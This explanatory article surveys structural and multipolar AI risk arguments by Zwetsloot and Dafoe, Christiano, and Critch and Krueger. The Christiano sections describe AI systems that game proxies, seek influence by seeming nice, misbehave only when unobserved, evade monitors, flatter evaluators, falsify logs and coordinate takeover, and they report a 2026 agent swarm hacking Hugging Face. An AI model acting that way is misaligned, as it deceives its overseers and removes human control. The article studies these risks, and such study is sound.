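# Structural and multipolar AI risk: the arguments of Christiano, Critch and Dafoe

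## Structure as a third source of risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, February 2019)

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, rather than from one person's malice or one machine's malfunction. The idea developed alongside a more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a single system becomes far more capable than people, pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and takes control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized that picture. Much of the technical research on preventing such a catastrophe aims at intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its user or operator wants. A system aligned in this sense can still make mistakes, and its user can still want something that harms other people.

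The single-system picture usually goes with a unipolar future, in which a single AI-enabled power dominates. In a multipolar future, several such powers compete. Competition often creates collective action problems, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. Overfishing in a shared sea is a standard example, because no captain gains by holding back alone.

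Between 2019 and 2021, five researchers argued in four texts that AI could lead to catastrophe without a malicious actor, a freak accident or a single rogue AI. The first text was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "Thinking About Risks From AI" (2019), a short article on the national security site Lawfare. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published "What Failure Looks Like" a month later. Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, wrote the research agenda ARCHES in 2020. Critch published "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" in 2021.

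### Beyond the last step

In early 2019 most discussion of AI policy divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk covered people using AI for bad ends, such as faking a politician's voice or turning a cheap drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Accident risk covered systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories useful but incomplete, because each focuses on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene.

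Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking how much the risk would fall if the agent nearest to the harm behaved differently, for example if the malicious user were harmless or the careless engineer were careful. If the risk would fall a great deal, misuse or accident is the right focus. If it would stay about the same, because somebody else in that position would have done much the same thing, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which skier set it off.

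Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like more than it proves that there was one.

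### How AI could change the structure

Their most developed AI example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, which is why states hide missiles in submarines and move them about on land. If AI and better sensors let one state sift enough data to track its rival's submarines, missiles and command posts, the rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate. In a crisis, the rival's leaders then have a reason to escalate early, because if they wait they may lose their weapons before they can use them. The state with the better tracking can foresee this, so it has its own reason to move first, even if neither government wants a war.

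In this scenario, AI would raise the risk of war even if the fighting itself involved no AI. The tracking need not work, since fear that it works is enough to create the pressure. Replacing either leader with a more patient one would only partly reduce the risk, because the successor would face the same exposed submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim that the scenario was likely, writing that it "remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is".

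They expected a similar pressure in cyber operations, where many analysts feared that AI would help attackers more than defenders and so push states to break into one another's networks pre-emptively. Outside security, the harms are slower. AI favours monopoly if it gives large firms increasing returns to scale, displaces labour if it makes machines cheaper than workers, and erodes privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell. To find such effects in advance, they proposed asking whether a new technology makes defensive moves look like offensive ones, makes a competition look winner-take-all, or creates a trade-off between a system's safety and its performance.

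### How structure changes AI: the Uber crash

Existing incentives, in turn, shape how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road at night. Commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected Herzberg in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

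That account fitted what investigators had published by then. Their preliminary report, as Fortune (2018) described it, said that Uber disabled the emergency braking built in by the car's maker, Volvo, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report came in November 2019, nine months after the article, and the picture in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is more mixed. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

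Uber's own software did fail technically. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do because of concern about false alarms. Even after that delay it did not brake hard, because the design allowed hard braking only when it could avoid a collision altogether.

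The article holds up fairly well on the Volvo brake, which was a separate system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The article's account of why Uber disabled the brake is less well supported. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module could not rank commands from both. The worry about false alarms does resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of an oversensitive brake, but the NTSB did not list competition with other firms among the causes. It named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and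 weak oversight of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, as well as Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The article's test is awkward to apply here. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so changing one agent's behaviour would have mattered a great deal that night. Yet it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Another driver, working alone for the same hours with as little supervision, would have been prone to the same lapse. The crash is weak evidence for market pressure as a cause and rather better evidence for the long causal chain. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert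 Sumwalt, as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

### Remedies, and the lack of anyone to impose them

If incentives produce the risk, better engineering alone will not remove it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy alongside the engineers and ethicists, since many of them study how wars, segregation or climate change come about without anyone necessarily intending them. They also proposed starting work early on shared norms and institutions. For these to hold, the parties must define the problem the same way, agree on where to draw lines, have the technology to monitor those lines, and be politically able to punish whoever crosses them.

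Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can supply all this, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money or expertise. In 2018, for example, Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars, and federal safety guidance was voluntary. This is harder between countries, because states have no legitimate authority above them that could impose even a perfect scheme. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents but still expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Each side can reason this way about the other, and Critch later based an imagined "flash war" on that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find some hope in two precedents, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal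 Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They add that such successes may last only "for a while". The United States left the missile treaty in 2002.

A recent example of such efforts came in November 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. After returning from the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding, that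 humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments put that understanding on record, in a White House statement and an official Chinese summary that echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

Judged by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions, the 2026 understanding has a rough line ("major" military action) but no public means of monitoring it or punishing a breach. The competitive pressure is also evident. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument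 implies that competition would test it, because keeping a human in the loop slows decisions and each side must trust the other to accept the delay.

### Does "structural" name anything?

Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, wanted to do more than add structure as a third perspective alongside accident and misuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. (An existential risk, or x-risk, threatens human extinction or something comparably final.) In Krueger's view, "accident" excuses developers by making the harm sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. The post describes a case in between, where somewhat selfish people knowingly accept a little risk to the world in return for a large personal gain.

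Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the old distinction is still needed. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody would have to want it, and calling it an "accident" corrects that assumption. Krueger answered, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Byrnes kept the word for any outcome the designers never wanted, however reckless they had been. But he also granted that if two sides fight a war with AI systems that do what their designers intend, and humanity dies in the crossfire, neither side was necessarily a bad actor.

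Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought that Krueger had the connotations backwards. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests a fault in the system for which no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the word. But he thought that without it, people conclude that developers should simply be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less so. Shah's worry has some force, because any participant can use the counterfactual test as an excuse by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. But the test only measures how far the risk would fall if one agent acted differently, and an act can be wrong even if the risk would hardly fall at all. The NTSB also separates cause from blame, since it determines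 causes but, by regulation, assigns no blame.

Jess Whittlestone and a co-author offered a milder, sympathetic criticism in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They treated structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. One can still ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a given risk. They allowed that some dangers need neither malice nor incompetence, such as the first part of Christiano's story, in which competition leads capable, well-meaning people to hand over control gradually.

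One of the two later went further in a comment under the post, arguing that when things go wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, so sorting risks by whichever is "mostly" to blame adds more confusion than it removes. Another comment there uses a finer scale taken from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. Krueger's selfish developers have their own place on that scale. But the scale grades one agent's state of mind, so it can't show whether replacing that agent would have changed anything. The point about mixed causes counts against treating "structural risk" as a third category, but it doesn't undermine Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since two disasters with the same mixture of motives can differ in whether stopping one person would have prevented them.

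Proponents of the metacrisis view make a much larger claim about structure, that AI risk, ecological damage and other global dangers are symptoms of shared underlying causes. Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on such dangers, looks for those causes in rivalry between companies and states that gain by leaving others to bear the harm they cause, while technology multiplies the damage this rivalry can do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how one technology and its surroundings affect each other, and hoped for agreements on AI like the one on ozone. If the metacrisis view is right, such an agreement would relieve only one symptom, and the same rivalry would produce other dangers. Their article does not support the claim of shared causes, because they identify structural causes case by case and do not try to show that the cases have one in common.

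## How control could be lost gradually, then suddenly (Christiano, March 2019)

Whittlestone and her co-author cited the first part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) as a danger that needs neither malice nor incompetence. The post as a whole is narrower and considers what happens if people build powerful AI without solving intent alignment. Part I describes a slow loss of control, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. Part II describes a sudden breakdown, "going out with a bang", caused by systems that tend to expand their own influence.

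Christiano meant the post to describe only a failure of intent alignment, though readers often take it for an argument about structure alone because companies, governments and competition fill its examples. He said so in the comments when replying to Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, who had listed dangers that the post left out, such as groups of humans who each use AI to build their own terrible version of utopia. Christiano considered most of these separate problems. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the risk therefore starts as accident risk, because the systems don't do what their makers intended. Structure explains why people deploy them widely anyway and then can't withdraw them.

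### Part I: getting what can be measured

Trial and error works when somebody can measure the result soon and often. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work best. Someone helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick measure of success, so they have to understand the question. This already gives measurable goals an advantage, and machine learning increases it. Machine learning builds a system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score. It can search far more strategies than any campaign office, but this only helps when there is a score to raise.

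One of Christiano's examples is the use of reported crime as a proxy for actual crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report half of them, so the police count 500. If better patrols halve the burglaries, the count falls to 250. It also falls to 250 if burglaries stay the same but half of the victims who used to report them stop. The proxy is useful while better patrols can still lower the count. Once they can't, a system that keeps searching for a lower count will find ways to reduce reporting instead, because its score doesn't penalize that. In Christiano's version, the police end up hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling safe.

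The city can patch the proxy, for instance by surveying residents anonymously, but the search then turns to whatever makes residents give reassuring answers. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, as people notice each problem, improve the measure and ban the worst abuses. As society grows more complicated, though, finding the flaws becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too, which requires another proxy. Meanwhile, the same thing happens elsewhere. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and when investors try to do some good with the money, the advisers around them convince them that they have succeeded.

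People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time. A country that slows down gives up its most productive tools while its rivals keep theirs, so it falls behind economically and militarily. The problem is structural in that one government's restraint would hardly reduce the risk. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two more reasons why delegation is hard to reverse. People would have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to instead, and they might not be sure that things were going badly until the AI systems already controlled the means of replacing them. He compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

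One commenter expected people to solve Part I by default. The commenter argued that the story assumes human reasoning stays about as strong as it is now, but that people could use increasingly capable AI to reason better, an approach Christiano had promoted. But helping someone find out what is true is one of Christiano's examples of a goal that is hard to measure. An AI adviser trained on whether people feel better informed may learn to convince them instead of informing them. So the objection works only if people can first solve part of the alignment problem and then use the resulting systems to solve the rest.

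Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, thought something like this would happen if alignment went fairly well. People would use fairly aligned AI to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control over the future. On this view, the world of Part I is unstable, and a long, comfortable decline is less likely than recovery or something much worse.

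### Part II: systems that seek influence

By "influence" Christiano meant control over events, and he gave control of the military as a central example. Persuasion is one way to gain influence, as are owning factories and commanding troops. A 2019 Vox article about the post took the word to mean skill at persuading people, as when a start-up founder wins over investors. Shulman pointed out the mistake, and Christiano agreed and admitted that his choice of word had probably misled people.

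In Christiano's argument, training tries out a huge number of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and keeps those that score well. Developers can't tell from the score alone whether a policy pursues the intended goal, because a policy with some other aim will also score well if it models the world well enough to account for the fact that good scores lead to deployment, trust and resources.

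Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He was worried because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He found some reassurance in the fact that training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing while it was still too simple for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he added that if the system still had an imperfect grasp of its goal when it became sophisticated, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small improvement in that grasp. He concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

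Another commenter objected with the real case of a system trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. If a system with the wrong goal plays along to gain influence, the commenter asked, why didn't this one finish the race and fool its supervisors? One answer is that it had no model of its supervisors, but the commenter doubted that adding one would change much, because manipulating a simulated supervisor would not produce more simulated power-ups. Someone replied that the worry was less about a system that is given a goal and works out that influence would help, and more about influence-seeking tendencies that spread inside a system because selection favours them. The boat example is therefore weak evidence against Part II, though it does show that a wrong goal can become apparent early and harmlessly.

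Once influence-seeking survives training, efforts to remove it can make it worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano (2023) gave a more concrete version in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop. Suppose an AI system disables a server and its developers mark that behaviour down. Further training might teach the system not to misbehave, or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to mark it down afterwards. Both lessons fit the feedback, and Christiano thought it unclear which one the system would learn. Automated monitors don't solve this problem, because developers would train them by similar methods and the same pressure would apply to them.

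### How a local shock becomes unrecoverable

In the early stages, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. People fix these failures, and if they do it well, they may never get a medium-sized warning that would justify an expensive response. Society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

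The trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would behave badly in response and enlarge the disturbance. Other systems would then face conditions unlike those they were trained on and fail too, while frightened people made further mistakes. Survivors can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. Christiano also allowed for a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders find one day that their orders are ignored and that their attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems.

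This account merges two mechanisms. Systems might fail because conditions are unfamiliar, or stop cooperating because cooperation no longer benefits them. In the 2023 talk, Christiano developed the second mechanism and compared it to a revolt or coup. While humans are firmly in control, a system that rebels alone will be stopped, often by other AI systems, so all of them cooperate. If each expects the others to rebel, that deterrent disappears. A war can bring about this shift by making humans slower to notice and correct problems, and each visible rebellion makes the next more attractive.

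In the comments on the 2019 post, Richard Ngo and Wei Dai argued over whether such a mass defection makes sense. The objection was that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make society more robust. By analogy, world leaders could in principle all launch coups at once, but people don't worry about that. The reply was that a catastrophe might offer a faster or surer route to influence than existing rules do, especially if the systems expected humans to reclaim power later. Another part of the reply was the example of the Chinese Warlord Era of the early twentieth century, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without strong coordination.

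The warlord example counters the claim that mass defection needs a binding agreement, but it doesn't show that the defectors would defeat systems that stayed loyal. The objector next treated this as the central issue and suggested that the answer depends on how powerful each system is. A group of systems that each had about as much power as a company would struggle to cause a catastrophe and profit from it against opposition, but systems as powerful as countries could do so fairly easily. When asked whether systems would eventually become that powerful if alignment remained unsolved, the objector answered "probably", but with a good deal of uncertainty.

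In a later comment, a reader criticised the whole sequence as vague. They had returned to the post for examples of influence-seeking behaviour and found that it did not specify what the failing systems would do, whether they would need control of armies or infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time. This lowered the reader's confidence in the scenario. The 2023 talk partly addresses cooperation but mostly leaves open the question about armies and infrastructure.

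### The use of force

Shulman objected instead that the post's wording hid the violence. He said readers came away thinking that no robot armies seize control in these scenarios, even though any effective army would be robotic by then. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He agreed that robot armies are an important aspect of Part II. But he expected failure to come before AI systems could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war against AI. He thought too much emphasis on armies would make human unity look like a solution, when it would only delay failure.

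Christiano conceded less on Part I. He thought developers could probably use fairly simple methods to stop AI systems from killing people. For example, a system could choose actions that are predicted to lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But the videos could still look fine after the world had gone badly wrong. Shulman reminded Christiano of Christiano's earlier warning that a system trained this way might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He therefore thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which people had already fixed crude faults like corrupted sensors.

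Those fixes would eventually fail too, and Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year. He conceded that Part I was misleading about this, especially its closing image of humanity spreading through the stars with its values reduced to one force among many. The "whimper" may therefore be brief in calendar time. He gave it so much space because he thought it was the last period when people could still change the outcome.

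### How researchers rated the scenarios in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported how specialists compared these stories with others. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among an "other" option and five scenarios: Bostrom's single hostile system, each of the two parts of Christiano's post, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

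The median answers were similar for all five scenarios, at between 10% and 12.5% each, with 20% for "other". Individuals disagreed sharply, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't measure how likely one is. They do show that by 2020 the median respondent considered Christiano's stories about as likely as the older picture. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario.

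### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents suggested that this possibility was no longer only theoretical. In November he told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

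Part I and Part II both predict that a system will adjust to its evaluator, in Part I because it pursues a proxy and in Part II because it gains by seeming nice, so this behaviour doesn't favour one part over the other. Whoever sets the reward can still steer a system that seeks only reward, whereas an influence-seeking system would give up reward once it could keep control without it. Christiano described in a 2023 talk how the two can converge. A system might flatter its evaluators, then write code that defeats their tests, then falsify logs, then compromise a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humans so that nobody can ever revise the reward. He did not expect systems to move steadily through these steps, because people would catch and punish most of the less extreme ones, so flattery today is poor evidence that a system would go as far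 as disempowering humans.

The post's worry about missing warnings looks weaker than it did in 2019. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) includes the line that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". But a warning may still not lead to an adequate response. Christiano wrote eight days later that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

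Christiano's published estimates rest on different assumptions. In September he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said he had not derived the figures from a precise model. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in mid-November, he said the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that, at the Toronto lectures, Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. The September figures allowed for the chance that developers or governments would slow down, but the coin flip estimate did not, so comparing it with the 15% doesn't show how far his view had moved.

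Christiano's account of the route to disaster has changed more clearly. In the 2019 post, he assumed that AI would spread widely through the economy before anything went badly wrong. He noted that very fast progress would make the outcome look more like the familiar single-system story, with the same problems arising inside a laboratory. By 2026 fast progress was his main concern. In the September statement he wrote that once AI fully automated AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Competition still mattered to him, because if a company paused while holding a dangerous system, the system might be leaked or stolen.

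The later accounts, like Part II, also describe a takeover that would be hard to recognise. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. A person on the street might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing AI. In the 2019 post, Christiano had likewise expected that many humans would sympathise with the AI systems, making a takeover hard to distinguish from an ordinary conflict.

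## Catastrophe with no single culprit (Critch and Krueger, 2020, and Critch, 2021)

Christiano's scenario begins with AI systems that don't do what their users intend. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated that failure as one part of a larger problem, in which many people and institutions use many AI systems that affect one another. They wrote for technical AI researchers and wanted to work out how human extinction could happen and which research might help prevent it. They did not try to show that extinction was likely.

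### Prepotent AI and human fragility

Critch and Krueger call AI prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people, not even all of humanity, could then stop or reverse the change. A technology that humanity could halt by acting together is therefore not prepotent, however unlikely people are to cooperate. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, including ones that rivals built to compete with each other, so a whole economy of machines could be prepotent even if no single machine in it was.

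Critch and Krueger avoided the more familiar word "superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI might become unstoppable with much less intelligence than that. A virus can kill an animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. Critch and Krueger thought that AI might become prepotent through fast replication, skill at science and engineering, or skill at manipulating people. They also wanted to avoid Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would behave roughly like a rational agent, because a collection of competing companies might not behave that way.

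Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is dangerous because of the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill us. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth globally and irreversibly, so without any effort to make it safe, it would probably bring about one of those fatal states. No particular route to extinction has to be likely, because losing any one of the many conditions we need to survive would be enough.

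The argument's weak point is its comparison of an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system to an arbitrarily generated planet. People build AI systems for human purposes, on an Earth that already supports human life, and have some chance to reject those that cause obvious harm, so the systems they build aren't a random draw from all possible ones. Critch and Krueger recognised that the odds depend on which systems people would build, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort they put into safety, but they declined to estimate how much would be enough. They cited both the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that catastrophic failures are normal in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled and research on organisations that run hazardous systems for decades without incident. The argument is a good reason not to deploy such AI carelessly, but it can't show that careful developers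 would fail.

### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation, one person with many assistants is single/multi, a committee overseeing one system is multi/single, and many people or institutions using many systems is multi/multi. A company counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough to act as one. Critch and Krueger prefer "delegation" to "alignment" because it is unclear what alignment means for a group. Calling a set of AI systems aligned could mean that each system serves its own user or that the systems' combined behaviour is what people want.

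Most technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on single/single delegation. In their multiplicity thesis, Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement won't last once it works for powerful AI. Outsiders will want a share of control because so much is at stake, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what is possible will try to build their own. Progress on single/single delegation can therefore do harm if it leads companies to release many systems that each suit their buyer before anyone has studied how the systems interact.

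ARCHES leaves open whether people could cope with this without technical preparation. Critch and Krueger find some reason for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Their pessimistic example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms run by competing firms. Critch and Russell (2023) later used the crash as an example of harm with no one primarily responsible in *TASRA*, which classifies AI's harms to society by who is accountable for them. They put the loss at over $1 trillion within minutes.

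The two examples differ mainly in speed. Governments had years to negotiate over the ozone layer, while the crash ended too quickly for any negotiation. But people reversed the damage afterwards, so the crash is better evidence that algorithms can act too fast for their owners to intervene than that the resulting harm would last. Critch and Krueger argued that researchers should study multi/multi delegation before society needs the answers, but they did not choose between the two views.

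### A machine economy that nobody deployed

ARCHES divides the risks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the deployment of AI that humanity can't survive. Such AI may be built by no single team, or its developers may fail to recognise that it is prepotent or misaligned. They may also release it deliberately, or it may be released against their wishes. Tier 2 covers social conditions that make such events more likely, such as races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement through reliance on machines, and poor public discussion of the risk.

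Critch later expanded the path from economic displacement (Type 2b) to uncoordinated development (Type 1a). It begins with idealistic people who set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Others follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first group with raw materials. If the corporations can eventually sustain and expand an economy without people, humans have nothing left to trade with them and so no leverage over them. The machine economy may then be prepotent. By the fragility argument, its waste or its use of resources would be dangerous to people by default, unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for humans who contribute nothing to production. No single person or group deployed this economy, so none was in a position to make it safe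 as a whole.

ARCHES gives too little support for the step from lost leverage to prepotence. People with nothing to trade might still own the corporations, tax them or send soldiers to shut them down. A machine economy becomes unstoppable only if all of these controls fail too.

Most of ARCHES describes 29 directions for technical research, grouped by type of delegation and by whether the work would help people understand AI systems, instruct them or control them. Critch and Krueger explain how each direction could reduce existential risk and how it could backfire. One multi/multi example is the search for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a person with an AI system. ARCHES illustrates the problem with Alice, a business owner who hires a search-optimisation firm to lay out her blog. When she falls behind her competitors in Google's rankings,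 she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes every post.

To study this mathematically, they start with a game in which two players each submit a computer program to play for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace their own. Let Q be an AI system and P a program that models a person, H. If P and Q are in equilibrium, and P's play against Q accurately predicts H's, there is some assurance that H can keep a stable place alongside Q. People may fail to reach such an equilibrium because they are slower than software or make worse decisions. They also can't open their minds to inspection. This matters because Critch showed in 2019 that programs able to read each other's code can prove to one another that they will cooperate, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever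 the other does. A highly cooperative machine economy might exclude people merely because nobody can prove mathematically that a person is trustworthy. The research could also backfire by helping AI systems interact stably with one another in ways that are bad for humans.

### The production web

ARCHES only sketched how displacement could end in extinction. Critch (2021) described it in detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process involving many agents that tends to run its course no matter which of them carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may also lead at different times without stopping the group from arriving, so the process is agent-agnostic. Someone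 who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold that friend back. Critch suspected that some routes to AI catastrophe are similar, so that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not prevent the outcome and might be harder than changing the structure around it.

His main story, the production web, starts with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers can automate nearly all of their own jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. These companies and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything eventually need no outside input. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement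 packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

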